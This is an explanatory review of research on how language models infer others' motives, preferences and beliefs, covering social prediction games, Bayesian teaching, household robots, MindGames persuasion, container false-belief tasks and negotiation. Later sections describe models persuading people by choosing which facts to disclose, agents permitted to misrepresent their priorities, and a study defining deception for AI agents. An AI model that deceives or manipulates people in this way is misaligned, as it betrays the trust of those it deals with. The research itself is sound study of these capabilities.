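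The researchers compared 526 candidate utility functions and chose one with seven parameters. The Bayesian model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives did. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sort people into types, as the moral alignments in the dungeon experiment do. People therefore seem to judge a stranger's generosity as a matter of degree rather than type. However, even the best-fitting model could still leave much of people's behaviour unexplained.

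In their choices, most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind. Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they initially expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead. Human observers therefore start with a partly mistaken prior and have to correct it using the choices they see.

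### Greed, caution and concern

The *Social Prediction Game* tests whether an observer can recognise a player's motives when the outcome also depends on an opponent's move. The player and opponent each cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, but the other two payoffs change from round to round. The observer sees the payoffs, predicts the player's move and then learns what it was.

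The table gives an example of each of the four resulting kinds of game. In each pair of payoffs, the player gets the first number if the opponent cooperates and the second if the opponent defects. A greedy player aims for the highest payoff, a risk-averse player avoids the lowest, and a player who cares only about the opponent does whatever leaves the opponent better off.

| Game | Payoffs for cooperating | Payoffs for defecting | Greedy player | Risk-averse player | Player concerned for the opponent |
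|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Game | 10 or 8 | 7 or 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Snowdrift Game | 10 or 8 | 13 or 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 10 or 2 | 7 or 5 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 or 2 | 13 or 5 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

No single game separates all three motives. Suppose the observer considers the motives equally likely and knows that players follow their motive 90 per cent of the time. If the player cooperates in the Snowdrift Game, the probability of greed falls to 5 per cent, and the other two motives rise to 47 per cent each. More rounds of Snowdrift would not separate those two, but if the player then cooperates in the Stag Hunt, the probability of concern for the opponent rises to 82 per cent.

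Counting how often a player cooperates does not distinguish greedy players from risk-averse ones, because both cooperate in half of the games. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior* distinguishes *motives*, the stable preferences behind such choices, from general tendencies such as cooperativeness. An observer who knows someone's motive can predict what they will do when the payoffs change.

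*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent language models, open and closed, on the game. The best came close to human accuracy when the players had ordinary human motives. But the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds, whereas people use what they have learned about a player's motives to predict better.

An observer can do well in this game without learning anything about the player. In the usual 16-round version, greedy and risk-averse players make the same move in eight rounds. An observer who assumes that everyone is greedy will therefore predict all of a greedy player's moves and half of a risk-averse player's, an average of 75 per cent. In earlier experiments, people predicted 87 per cent of greedy players' moves and 56 per cent of risk-averse players' moves, an average of about 72 per cent. Near-human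 accuracy is thus weak evidence that a model has inferred a player's motives, and improvement over the rounds is a better sign.

The *Inspection Game* tests whether the observer can apply a known motive in a new setting. The player becomes an employee who can work or shirk, and the observer becomes the employer, who can pay to inspect the employee. A greedy employee shirks, because being paid for no work is the best outcome. A risk-averse employee works to avoid being caught and losing the wage. People who had watched the player in the first game offered about a third more to inspect a greedy employee than a risk-averse one. Shrestha and colleagues found that the language models did not recognise the player's motives or carry them over to the new game.

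They suggest that language models may lack the reasoning ability to do this, but the first failure may have caused the second, since a model that never identified the motive cannot transfer it. To test transfer separately, an experimenter could tell the model that the player is greedy and see whether the model pays to inspect.

Newer models can play the Inspection Game well. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), GPT-5's average payoffs did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-4.1 also reached that level when prompted to predict the opponent's choice before making its own. The account that best fit the human players' choices was that they considered how their moves would influence the opponent. But a player can do well in this game by adapting to the opponent's moves, without identifying a motive that would apply elsewhere.

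### Do models learn more from more choices?

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much models learn from each further choice, using the five-round flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later adopted. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the traveller chose. The traveller can prefer high or low values of each feature, strongly or weakly, or have no preference. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the traveller who has no preferences at all.

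After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. They compared it with a Bayesian assistant that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 travellers and updates them exactly. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Observer | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds | Gain per extra round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
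| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 3.3 |
| People | 39% | 47% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 0 |

Most of the models learned almost nothing after the first round. The large Llama model, however, gained more than half as much per round as the Bayesian assistant and more than people did. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is one of the newer models trained to reason at length before answering.

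The small Gemma model still scored 37 per cent when Qiu and colleagues extended the interaction to 30 rounds. They also tried flights chosen to reveal as much as possible about the traveller, such as two that differ only in price. With the most revealing sets, the Bayesian assistant was almost always right, but Gemma did no better than before. Asking Gemma to reason step by step raised its score only to 39 per cent.

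Some of Gemma's errors came after the inference. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, it still recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. They also had Gemma rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, and a program that chose flights from those ratings was right 48 per cent of the time. The ratings evidently contained some information that Gemma's recommendations did not reflect. But 48 per cent is still far below the Bayesian assistant's 81, so Gemma had also inferred the preferences poorly.

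The models' initial assumptions about travellers also reduced their accuracy. Before it was given any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that travellers would prefer cheap, short and early flights, as most people probably do. Gemma was less accurate for travellers whose tastes were further from its initial predictions, but the Bayesian assistant was no less accurate for them.

People made similar mistakes. One traveller cared mainly about leaving early and not at all about price, but twice chose a flight that was also the cheapest. In another round, 60 per cent of the participants recommended the cheapest flight, but the traveller chose a more expensive one that left at six in the morning. Qiu and colleagues describe this as reliance on a simple rule, though it was a reasonable guess if the participants' only evidence was the traveller's earlier choices.

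### What training changed

The researchers then trained the three smallest models on example conversations, ten for each of the 624 travellers. As in the later study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the examples contained either the traveller's actual choices or the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The researchers call the second method *Bayesian teaching*. The table shows the results for Gemma.

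| Training | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five rounds | Gain per extra round, in points | Hotels, after five rounds | Shopping, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 0 | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 2.8 | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian assistant's answers | 57% | 76% | 4.8 | 66% | 73% |

After Bayesian teaching, Gemma learned from each additional round at about four-fifths of the Bayesian assistant's rate. Llama 3 8B improved about as much as Gemma, and Qwen 2.5 7B improved somewhat less.

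A model learns more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers. In the first round, the correct answer depends on tastes that the traveller has not yet revealed, so a model cannot work it out from the conversation. It can learn how the assistant's guess follows from the choices so far. To check whether wrong answers might help simply by adding variety, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers with 40 per cent replaced by random mistakes, and it reached only 45 per cent.

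Because the training examples covered every possible traveller, the flight scores alone do not show that a model can infer unfamiliar preferences. The hotel and shopping tasks are a stronger test. The hotels had features that the training never mentioned, such as amenities and distance from the city centre. The shopping task used real products with long descriptions, and each shopper had specific requirements, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. An exact Bayesian observer is impractical to write for that task, so the researchers compared the result with a Gemma model they had trained directly on shopping, which reached 84 per cent.

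Training did not always make a model's stated beliefs match its recommendations, so asking a model what it has inferred may not be enough to find out. After training, Qwen's recommendations were 68 per cent accurate, but a program that chose flights using Qwen's ratings of the traveller's preferences was right only 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

Real travellers were harder to predict. Five hundred people stated their preferences and then chose flights in five rounds, but their choices matched those preferences only 60 per cent of the time. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve. On new sets of flights, scored against each person's stated preferences, untrained Gemma began ahead of the trained versions but became less accurate as it saw more choices.

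The trained models did better with these people than the Bayesian assistant that had taught them. The simulated travellers never made careless choices, and the assistant made no allowance for them. A Bayesian assistant that used the Boltzmann rule to allow for such choices would have been a fairer standard for human travellers.

### Keeping a profile of a partner

Language models increasingly work in teams, where each has to judge how far to rely on the others. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues had models keep written profiles of their partners. The model rates each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and gives evidence for each rating. Four of the traits describe *warmth*, including trustworthiness and maliciousness, and four describe *competence*, including ability and reliability. The model updates the profile after each interaction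 and reads it before its next decision.

To check the profiles against the truth, the researchers had Qwen3-8B play 50 rounds at a time with scripted partners. A partner's warmth was its probability of choosing the cooperative action, and its competence was the probability that the action succeeded. The model saw both the action and its result, so it could in principle distinguish a partner that tried to help and failed from one that did not try. Some partners were perfectly consistent, while others were erratic, with probabilities of 15 or 85 per cent.

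The next table shows how well the model judged whether its partner was competent and cooperative. Scores are given as *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Judgement | Prisoner's Dilemma, all partners | Prisoner's Dilemma, erratic partners | Stag Hunt, all partners | Stag Hunt, erratic partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
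| Competent, without a profile | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Competent, with a profile | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cooperative, without a profile | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Cooperative, with a profile | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Writing the profile clearly helped, even compared with a model that had the full history and instructions to reason about it but wrote no profile. The F1 scores are easy to misread, though. If half of the partners are cooperative, an observer who calls all of them cooperative normally scores 0.67, while one who calls none of them cooperative scores 0 despite being right half the time. Compared with 0.67, the score of 0.81 in the Stag Hunt is good, 0.73 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is modest, and 0.49 with erratic partners is poor.

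The model also earned more. In the Stag Hunt, the deviation from the best possible payoff fell from 65 to 15 per cent, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it fell from 135 to 78 per cent. The Stag Hunt result is better evidence that the model inferred its partner's character, because the best move there depends on whether the partner cooperates. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner ignores its moves always earns more by defecting, so it can play well without knowing the partner's character.

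Abdurahman and colleagues also tested the method on teams of agents that wrote code, drafted research proposals, bargained or played Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to deceive the villagers. Team performance usually improved, but only the Werewolf agents had been assigned traits, so better scores in the other tasks do not show that the profiles were accurate. Coordination and task scores also did not always rise together. In one of the coding set-ups, Qwen agents' coordination score rose from 74.3 to 86.5 with profiles, but their task score fell from 57.4 to 56.8. When bargaining, GPT-4o-mini agents coordinated worse with profiles than without them.

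The content of the profiles mattered. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable profiles that varied little between partners, whereas Qwen's profiles distinguished more sharply between partners and usually helped more. On the research task, however, Qwen agents scored 76.0 with GPT-4o-mini's profiles and 70.0 with their own.

Werewolf offers a partial check on the profiles' accuracy, because each player has a known role. In their profiles, agents rated villagers on average 0.75 points more trustworthy and 0.73 points less malicious than werewolves, a real but small difference on a seven-point scale. Agents were also more likely to vote out players they had rated as malicious, which shows that they acted on their profiles, but they could have done so even if the profiles had been wrong.

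Even an accurate warmth rating gives little information about a player's motives. The scripted partners cooperated with a fixed probability and the payoff rules never changed, so the model could judge their warmth by counting how often they cooperated. A greedy player in the Social Prediction Game cooperates half the time and would get a middling warmth rating, but anyone who knew the player's motive and the payoffs could predict every move.

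## Does fuller information correct the models' judgements?

An experimenter can give an observer more information by lengthening the record of an agent's actions, as Gusmão and colleagues did in their planning puzzles. An experimenter can also keep the task the same and add other facts, such as a map of the surroundings, who saw what, or what the other party wants. With each kind of information, the observer no longer has to work out a different part of the problem, so what an improvement means depends on which kind was added.

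### A complete map of the house

Szlatincsán and colleagues compared several additions in their household simulation, where the same language model plays both a robot and a person who cannot talk to each other. The researchers ran 1,000 tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen, with each of four models: Llama 3.1 (8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2.

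The researchers could add two things to what each agent had seen for itself, each available only while the agents were in the same room:

- Shared object knowledge. Each agent learns the position and state of every object that the other has come across. Nothing marks these facts as coming from the partner.
- A view of the partner. Each agent reads a short description of what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple, and also learns which objects the other can see at that moment.

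In half the runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The table shows how often the robot named the right type of action, such as "pick" or "navigate".

| Model | Only what the robot has seen | With shared object knowledge | With a view of the partner | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 43.6% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
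| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0% | 49.4% | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9% | 37.1% | 43.8% | 49.0% |

Every model improved, although neither addition included information about the partner's plans. The agents in the person's role improved by similar amounts. The models improved much more at predicting the type of action the partner would take than its main object or place. Action-type accuracy rose by almost 15 points on average. Among predictions with the right type, the share that also named the right main object or place rose by only 4.2 points for the robot and 1.0 for the person.

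Gemini gained about as much from object knowledge as from seeing its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent with the same facts as its partner can predict the partner's actions by working out what it would do itself. This would work unusually well here because the partner is a copy of the same model, but it might fail with a real person.

These figures use the lenient score described earlier, which also counts the partner's current action as a correct answer. An agent that reads "walking in the living room" can therefore answer "walking" and be marked correct without any idea why the partner is walking. To predict that the partner will then put a cup down on the table, the agent needs at least a rough idea of what the partner is trying to do. Only the second kind of answer is evidence about how well the agent infers intentions, so it should be scored separately.

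When the researchers counted only the next action, accuracy fell by more than a third on average. For the larger Llama model, the benefit of seeing the partner fell from about 14 points to about 7. Even this stricter score includes some predictions that require no insight into a goal, because once the partner has finished for good, the only correct prediction is that it will do nothing more. In the DeepSeek runs without either addition, this applied to 39 per cent of the robot's predictions.

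In the full-observation control, a complete map raised the Llama models' best strict scores by about 8 points for the robot and 13 for the person. But the smaller model did worse on the robot. Even its best lenient score was below the 37.9 per cent it had reached with a partial map.

The fall suggests that the small model handled the extra facts badly, but doesn't prove it, because the complete map also changed what the partner did. Some evidence from partial observation also points to overload. Seeing the partner improved the small model's guesses about action types, but when it got the type right, it named all the details correctly less often (45.5 per cent of the time, down from 49.4). Szlatincsán and colleagues think the longer prompt crowded out its reasoning about objects.

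Accurate information can also worsen a model's own performance. Without the prediction step, the small Llama model completed 60.9 per cent of tasks with neither addition, 54.3 per cent with shared object knowledge alone, and 62.3 per cent with both additions. The researchers attribute the drop to objects that kept appearing on the model's map without any sign that the partner was already dealing with them, though they did not test this directly.

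The complete map did not stop the agents from getting in each other's way, either. The smaller Llama model still did about 94 per cent as much unnecessary rearranging as in its best result under partial observation, and the larger one 86 per cent. Since neither agent had outdated facts, Szlatincsán and colleagues call this a failure of coordination rather than perception. It does not necessarily show that the agents failed to infer each other's intentions. Two agents with the same map may both decide to fetch the same cup, and even if each reasons well about the other, that does not determine which of them should give way.

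When agents worked together, making them predict each other lowered the share of completed tasks in 19 of 20 comparisons, including all four with the complete map. The researchers suspect that agents acted on wrong predictions and left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them.

### Given another party's beliefs and wishes, or having to ask

The household study hid facts about objects, while *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) hid facts about a mind. In its game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target knows five. The persuader cannot lie but can choose which facts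 to pass on.

In one game, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and initially prefers C. The target switches to A after learning that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also mentions that B slows development and increases trust, the target chooses B. In every game, the persuader wins by passing on the right two of the four missing facts and loses by passing on all four.

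The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteered anything. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and could win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, it had to ask the target for this information.

The main model was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, so the result describes a model that is now two years old. In the revealed condition it won 78 per cent of games, and the 124 human participants won 22 per cent of theirs. In the hidden condition, people won 29 per cent and o1-preview did 11 points worse, which was not reliably above the 10 per cent that the researchers allowed for chance. (The paper's figures for its exact rate vary between about 10 and 20 per cent.)

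o1-preview did well when it was given the facts, but in the hidden condition it could also have got them by asking. The language models asked about everything they needed to know in at most 23 per cent of games, compared with about 40 per cent for people. In its first message, o1-preview shared 2.3 facts on average, while people shared 0.5. People also won more often as the conversation went on, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight. Guiomar and colleagues would count much of the models' shortfall in the hidden condition as sampling loss, the part of an error that comes from gathering the wrong evidence.

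Moore and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the hidden game. Hinting to o1-preview that it might ask questions did not help. It won 60 per cent of games when it first read an example of a successful game, and 80 per cent when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and passing on a fact, about as many as when it could see the target's mind. Both rates come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had them.

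Models that did not reason at length struggled instead to work out which facts to pass on, and knowing the target's state of mind did not solve this. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models won 20 per cent of games or fewer even in the revealed condition. The changes to the hidden game made them ask more questions, in some cases in every game, but they did not win more often.

People did no better when they were shown the target's knowledge and values, and scored slightly lower. They often asked about these even when the answers were on the screen. A player may have to keep track of 17 facts, and the researchers suspect that many participants did not fully understand the instructions. Some participants never won a game, while others won nearly all of theirs. Human performance in the revealed condition is therefore a poor guide to how well a player could do with that information.

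### Winning people over without asking them much

The same group repeated the experiment with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and then replaced the program with human targets. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions with people. In the first, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing what best suited the role. In the second, they chose according to their own views, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

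| Target | Persuader | Success when mental states are revealed | Success when they are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People playing a role | People | 35% | 34% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own views | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 showed the same pattern as o1-preview. In the hidden condition it asked 4.7 questions per game, not far below the 6.1 that people asked, so a failure to ask cannot fully explain the result this time. But o3 also gave away 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates mental states with behaviour without understanding how one causes the other. They acknowledge other possibilities, including trouble planning over many steps or keeping track of what the target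 knows. The program's unhelpful manner may also have put o3 at a disadvantage, and the classifier that interpreted the messages sometimes made mistakes.

With human role-players as targets, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won 51 per cent. The researchers calculated that the program, given the same disclosures, would have chosen o3's proposal in 2 per cent of games. The role-players' choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the program's would have, and in 19 per cent of games served them better, so carelessness does not explain the difference. Unlike the program, people may volunteer what they know and want, and may go along with the persuader when two proposals suit them equally well.

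These samples are small. After exclusions, o3 had 43 hidden and 35 revealed games with role-players, and only 23 and 18 with people who followed their own views. The rise from 43 to 94 per cent in that last group is not statistically reliable if the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. The evidence that o3 persuaded people better than chance in the hidden condition is much stronger. This result means that successful persuasion is weak evidence that a persuader has worked out what the other person believes or wants.

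### A list in place of a story

In the MindGames studies, the extra information was new to the persuader, but in Ackerman's container game, it could already be worked out from the story and the rules. In one story, for example, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room, and D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The list that replaces this story includes B's belief that the bag contains an apple.

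The next table compares seven of the more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the seven weakest still available. All had to choose an action without writing out any reasoning. A player that always took the same action would score 50 per cent.

| What the player has to recognise | More capable models, story | More capable models, list | Weakest models, story | Weakest models, list |
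|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own knowledge may be out of date | 53.2% | 91.9% | 39.3% | 48.9% |
| Whether a teammate knows what is in the container | 89.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 42.9% | 50.2% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | 48.4% | 49.1% |

An ideal observer could already work out everything in the list from the story and rules. The information limit is therefore the same in both versions, and the capable models' improvement must come from a smaller inferential limit. Models also did much better on the same stories, with no new facts, when they were allowed to reason in writing, which supports the same conclusion. Their written reasoning typically restated who knew what before they acted.

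The first row shows the largest gain. If the player has left the room and others are still inside, the contents of a container may have changed, so the player should ask its teammate. Five of the seven capable models scored exactly 50 per cent with the story and 100 per cent with the list. GPT-4o also reached 100 per cent, but DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0 to 43.3 per cent. The list supplies much of the inference, because it states what was in the container when the player left and adds the reminder "Things can happen while you are out of the room". The rules imply this, but the models had to apply it to themselves.

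The gain was smaller when the player had to tell teammates from opponents. This task is the closest to inferring intentions, since only a teammate wants the player to succeed. Even with the list, the model still has to work out who does.

A second control makes it harder to say which step fails. Ackerman kept the stories but asked the models directly what the teammate believed was in the container. Six of the capable models answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time on average. They could evidently work out a false belief when asked about it, but often did not act on it when choosing a move. The same models were right only 61.5 per cent of the time when asked whether they themselves knew for certain what a container held, so they often failed to make that inference even when asked directly.

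Six of the seven weakest models did not improve consistently when given the list. The exception, Kimi K2, improved on all four tasks, for example from 40.0 to 81.7 per cent at telling true beliefs from false ones. Ackerman's explanation is that a player has to establish what everyone knows and then choose the action that follows from it. The list provides only the first step, so a model that cannot do the second gains little. In the example, the player has to see that B's wrong belief will lose the team a point, while telling B the truth will lose it only half a point.

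The weak models apparently understood the list of beliefs, since each answered a separate comprehension question correctly on at least 175 of 180 trials. But two of them did much worse when given the list. Qwen3-Next-80B, for instance, fell from 40.0 per cent to zero at telling true beliefs from false ones. Ackerman thinks these two models treated the list as a list of correct answers.

### When an estimate beats the truth

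The most direct way to give the observer fuller information is to tell it what the other party intends. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent that knew its partner's true intention with one that had to estimate it. The agents were tested in SOTOPIA, an environment where two language models, each with a private goal, act out a social situation such as a negotiation.

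The estimating agent works much as LAIP does. GPT-4o lists three to five intentions that the partner might have, and their probabilities are revised after every remark. The acting model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, reads the result before it replies. The method also calculates a confidence score,

C = 1 − H ÷ ln(k)

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and k is the number of intentions on the list. C is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when only one remains possible. With four intentions at 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, C is about 0.32. When confidence is low, the agent is supposed to ask questions, and when it is high, to pursue its goal more boldly.

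GPT-4o also scored the conversations. The overall score averages seven things: achieving one's goal, believability, the relationship with the partner, knowledge gained, respect for social norms, keeping secrets, and financial benefit.

| What Qwen2.5-7B knew about its partner's intention | Goal score, all situations | Overall score, all situations | Goal score, hard situations | Overall score, hard situations |
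|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 | – |
| An estimate | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 | 3.14 |
| The truth | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 | 3.03 |

The agent with the estimate had an overall score 0.07 points higher than the agent with the truth across all 90 situations, and 0.11 points higher on the 14 hardest. The percentages in the paper's text are smaller than these figures imply. Xia and colleagues conclude that an agent that keeps track of its uncertainty is more adaptable than one that is certain.

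A less surprising explanation is that the scoring and setup favoured the estimating agent. One of the seven scores rewards an agent for gaining knowledge, and an agent that already knows its partner's intention has less reason to ask questions. The estimating agent's prompts also encouraged it to ask natural questions and reason strategically, and it received a fresh analysis from a larger model on every turn. The other agent was told only its partner's intention. Xia and colleagues did not report the seven scores separately, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed.

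The agent given the truth scored higher on goals than the estimating agent in both sets of situations, as one would expect. If the overall score is a plain average, the estimating agent must have gained about 0.8 points in total on the other six scores to finish ahead overall. Even with the truth, Qwen scored 7.62 on goals, below the 8.19 that GPT-4o scored as the acting model with no extra help. Qwen no longer had to find out its partner's intention, so most of its remaining difficulty was presumably in knowing what to do about it.

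It is doubtful that any of these scores measures inference, because an agent can protect the relationship and keep its secrets by being polite even if it misreads its partner, and can bargain badly even if it reads the partner well. Xia and colleagues knew every partner's true goal, so they could have checked what probability the agent gave it at the end of each conversation, but they don't report this. They also used GPT-4o to play the partner, estimate the partner's intentions and judge the result. The intentions may have been unusually easy for GPT-4o to infer from text it had generated itself, and its judgements may have favoured conversations that followed its own advice. A useful control would be to give a third agent a plausible but false account of its partner's intention. If that agent scored as well as the others, the benefit could not have come from inferring the intention correctly.

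### What each limit would look like

If a model's accuracy rises from 40 to 70 per cent when an experimenter adds information, the rise could reflect either limit or both, depending on how well an ideal observer would have done.

| Source of the model's errors | Ideal observer before | Ideal observer after | What the model's 40 and 70 per cent mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information limit | 40% | 70% | The model did as well as the evidence allowed both times |
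| Inferential limit | 100% | 100% | The addition did some of the model's reasoning for it |
| Both | 60% | 100% | Missing facts first cost 40 points and poor inference 20; afterwards poor inference costs 30 |

If the model judges the same events less accurately when given more facts, the problem is with its reasoning or with how much text it can handle.

The capable models in the container game fit the second row, because the stories already contained the answers. An ideal MindGames player would also win almost every game in both conditions, because the program answers any question truthfully. But o1-preview failed largely because it didn't ask questions, and the table has no row for that kind of failure. An experimenter can identify it by giving the model the answers to questions it could have asked and checking whether it then succeeds.

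The larger Llama model's improvement on the household tasks could belong in the first or third row of the table, because there is no ideal-observer score to compare it with. The SOTOPIA result cannot go in any row until someone measures how often the agent's estimates were correct.

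## What misleads models when the other agent bargains or deceives?

In most of the experiments so far, the observed agent had no interest in what the observer concluded. The student looking for lunch did not walk past a truck to influence the observer, and the MindGames target answered every question truthfully. But negotiators and liars may choose their words and actions partly to shape what the observer believes, because that belief affects what they get.

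### A walk with an audience

Suppose the woman in the café example is friends with the owner of café B, who is watching the street. Both cafés are open. The woman wants her friend to think B is her favourite, so being seen going there is worth 3 to her.

| If the favourite is | Utility of going to A | Utility of going to B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
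| Café B | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If she goes to B, the probability that B is her favourite rises from 0.5 to 0.78, compared with 0.97 when nobody is watching. A friend who forgets that she may be putting on a show will still estimate 0.97. If she goes to A, the probability that A is her favourite rises to 0.94, compared with 0.66 when nobody is watching, because she risked disappointing her friend. When an agent has a reason to put on a show, actions that fit the show are weaker evidence of its preferences, and actions that spoil it are stronger evidence.

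Saying something usually takes less effort than a long walk. If the woman would praise café B whichever café she preferred, her praise should not change the friend's mind. If she always praises B when it is her favourite and does so 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, her praise raises the probability that B is her favourite from 0.5 to 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77. The friend therefore needs to estimate how often she would say the same thing if it were false.

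*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. A deceiver has to think about how the observer will interpret each action. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) gives the example of a red player who is hiding their side and considering a shot. The shot will look like a typical red move to a blue player who knows that the shooter can see a character called the general, but it may reveal nothing to a blue player who is unaware of the general.

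### Fluent negotiations, poor deals

Negotiation is a useful test because each side has a reason to hide what it wants, while the experimenter, who sets the preferences, knows the right answer. In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations between language models from two families, based on 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts. The agents negotiated five issues with five possible outcomes each, which gives 3,125 possible deals. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to it. The instructions told agents to describe their priorities truthfully in half the negotiations and explicitly allowed them to misrepresent those priorities in the other half.

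The researchers designed the issues so that reaching a good agreement depended on understanding the other side. On two of the issues, both sides could gain by trading concessions. Suppose salary is worth 40 points to a candidate and 15 to an employer, while the start date is worth 15 to the candidate and 40 to the employer. If they split the difference on both, each side gets 27.5 points. If the candidate gets the salary and the employer gets the date, each side gets 40. On another issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

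The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. The next table compares their deals with deals chosen at random from all those both sides would have accepted.

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else would be better for one side without being worse for the other | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
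| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Only the difference in joint value was statistically reliable. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, the agents did no better than chance. Human negotiators often make the same mistake, assuming that interests conflict when they don't.

Deception was probably not the main cause of the lost value. The agents lost 21.6 per cent of the joint value when they could misrepresent their priorities and 19.5 per cent when they had to be truthful, a difference that could be due to chance. But an agent allowed to mislead might not do so, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether models can detect lies.

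### The reader's own interests

Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked questions about them. They call these questions "probes", but they are unrelated to the classifiers of that name. They used nine versions of the questions for each of the two sides in each negotiation, or 2,880 probes in total. A single language model, the reader, answered all of them.

In the role of one of the negotiators, the reader correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It recognised the issue both sides agreed on only 36.9 per cent of the time. It did about equally well in the role of an outsider reading the transcript. Li and colleagues conclude that taking part in a negotiation gave no advantage, but the reader never really took part. It saw the same transcript in both roles, and because the two model families always negotiated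 with each other, a model from another family had done the bargaining in at least half of the cases.

The remaining versions each changed one thing. In the most important pair, the reader was an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind. Its points table matched the preferences of the negotiator it was judging in one version and opposed them in the other. The researchers used an outsider because changing a negotiator's own table would have made its recorded moves look senseless.

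| What the researchers changed | Top priority correct in each version | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own interests (matching or opposed) | 66.6% and 51.6% | 15.0 points |
| The negotiator's tone (assertive or accommodating) | 52.5% and 47.2% | 5.3 points |
| The negotiator's status (senior or junior) | 52.8% and 52.8% | 0 points |

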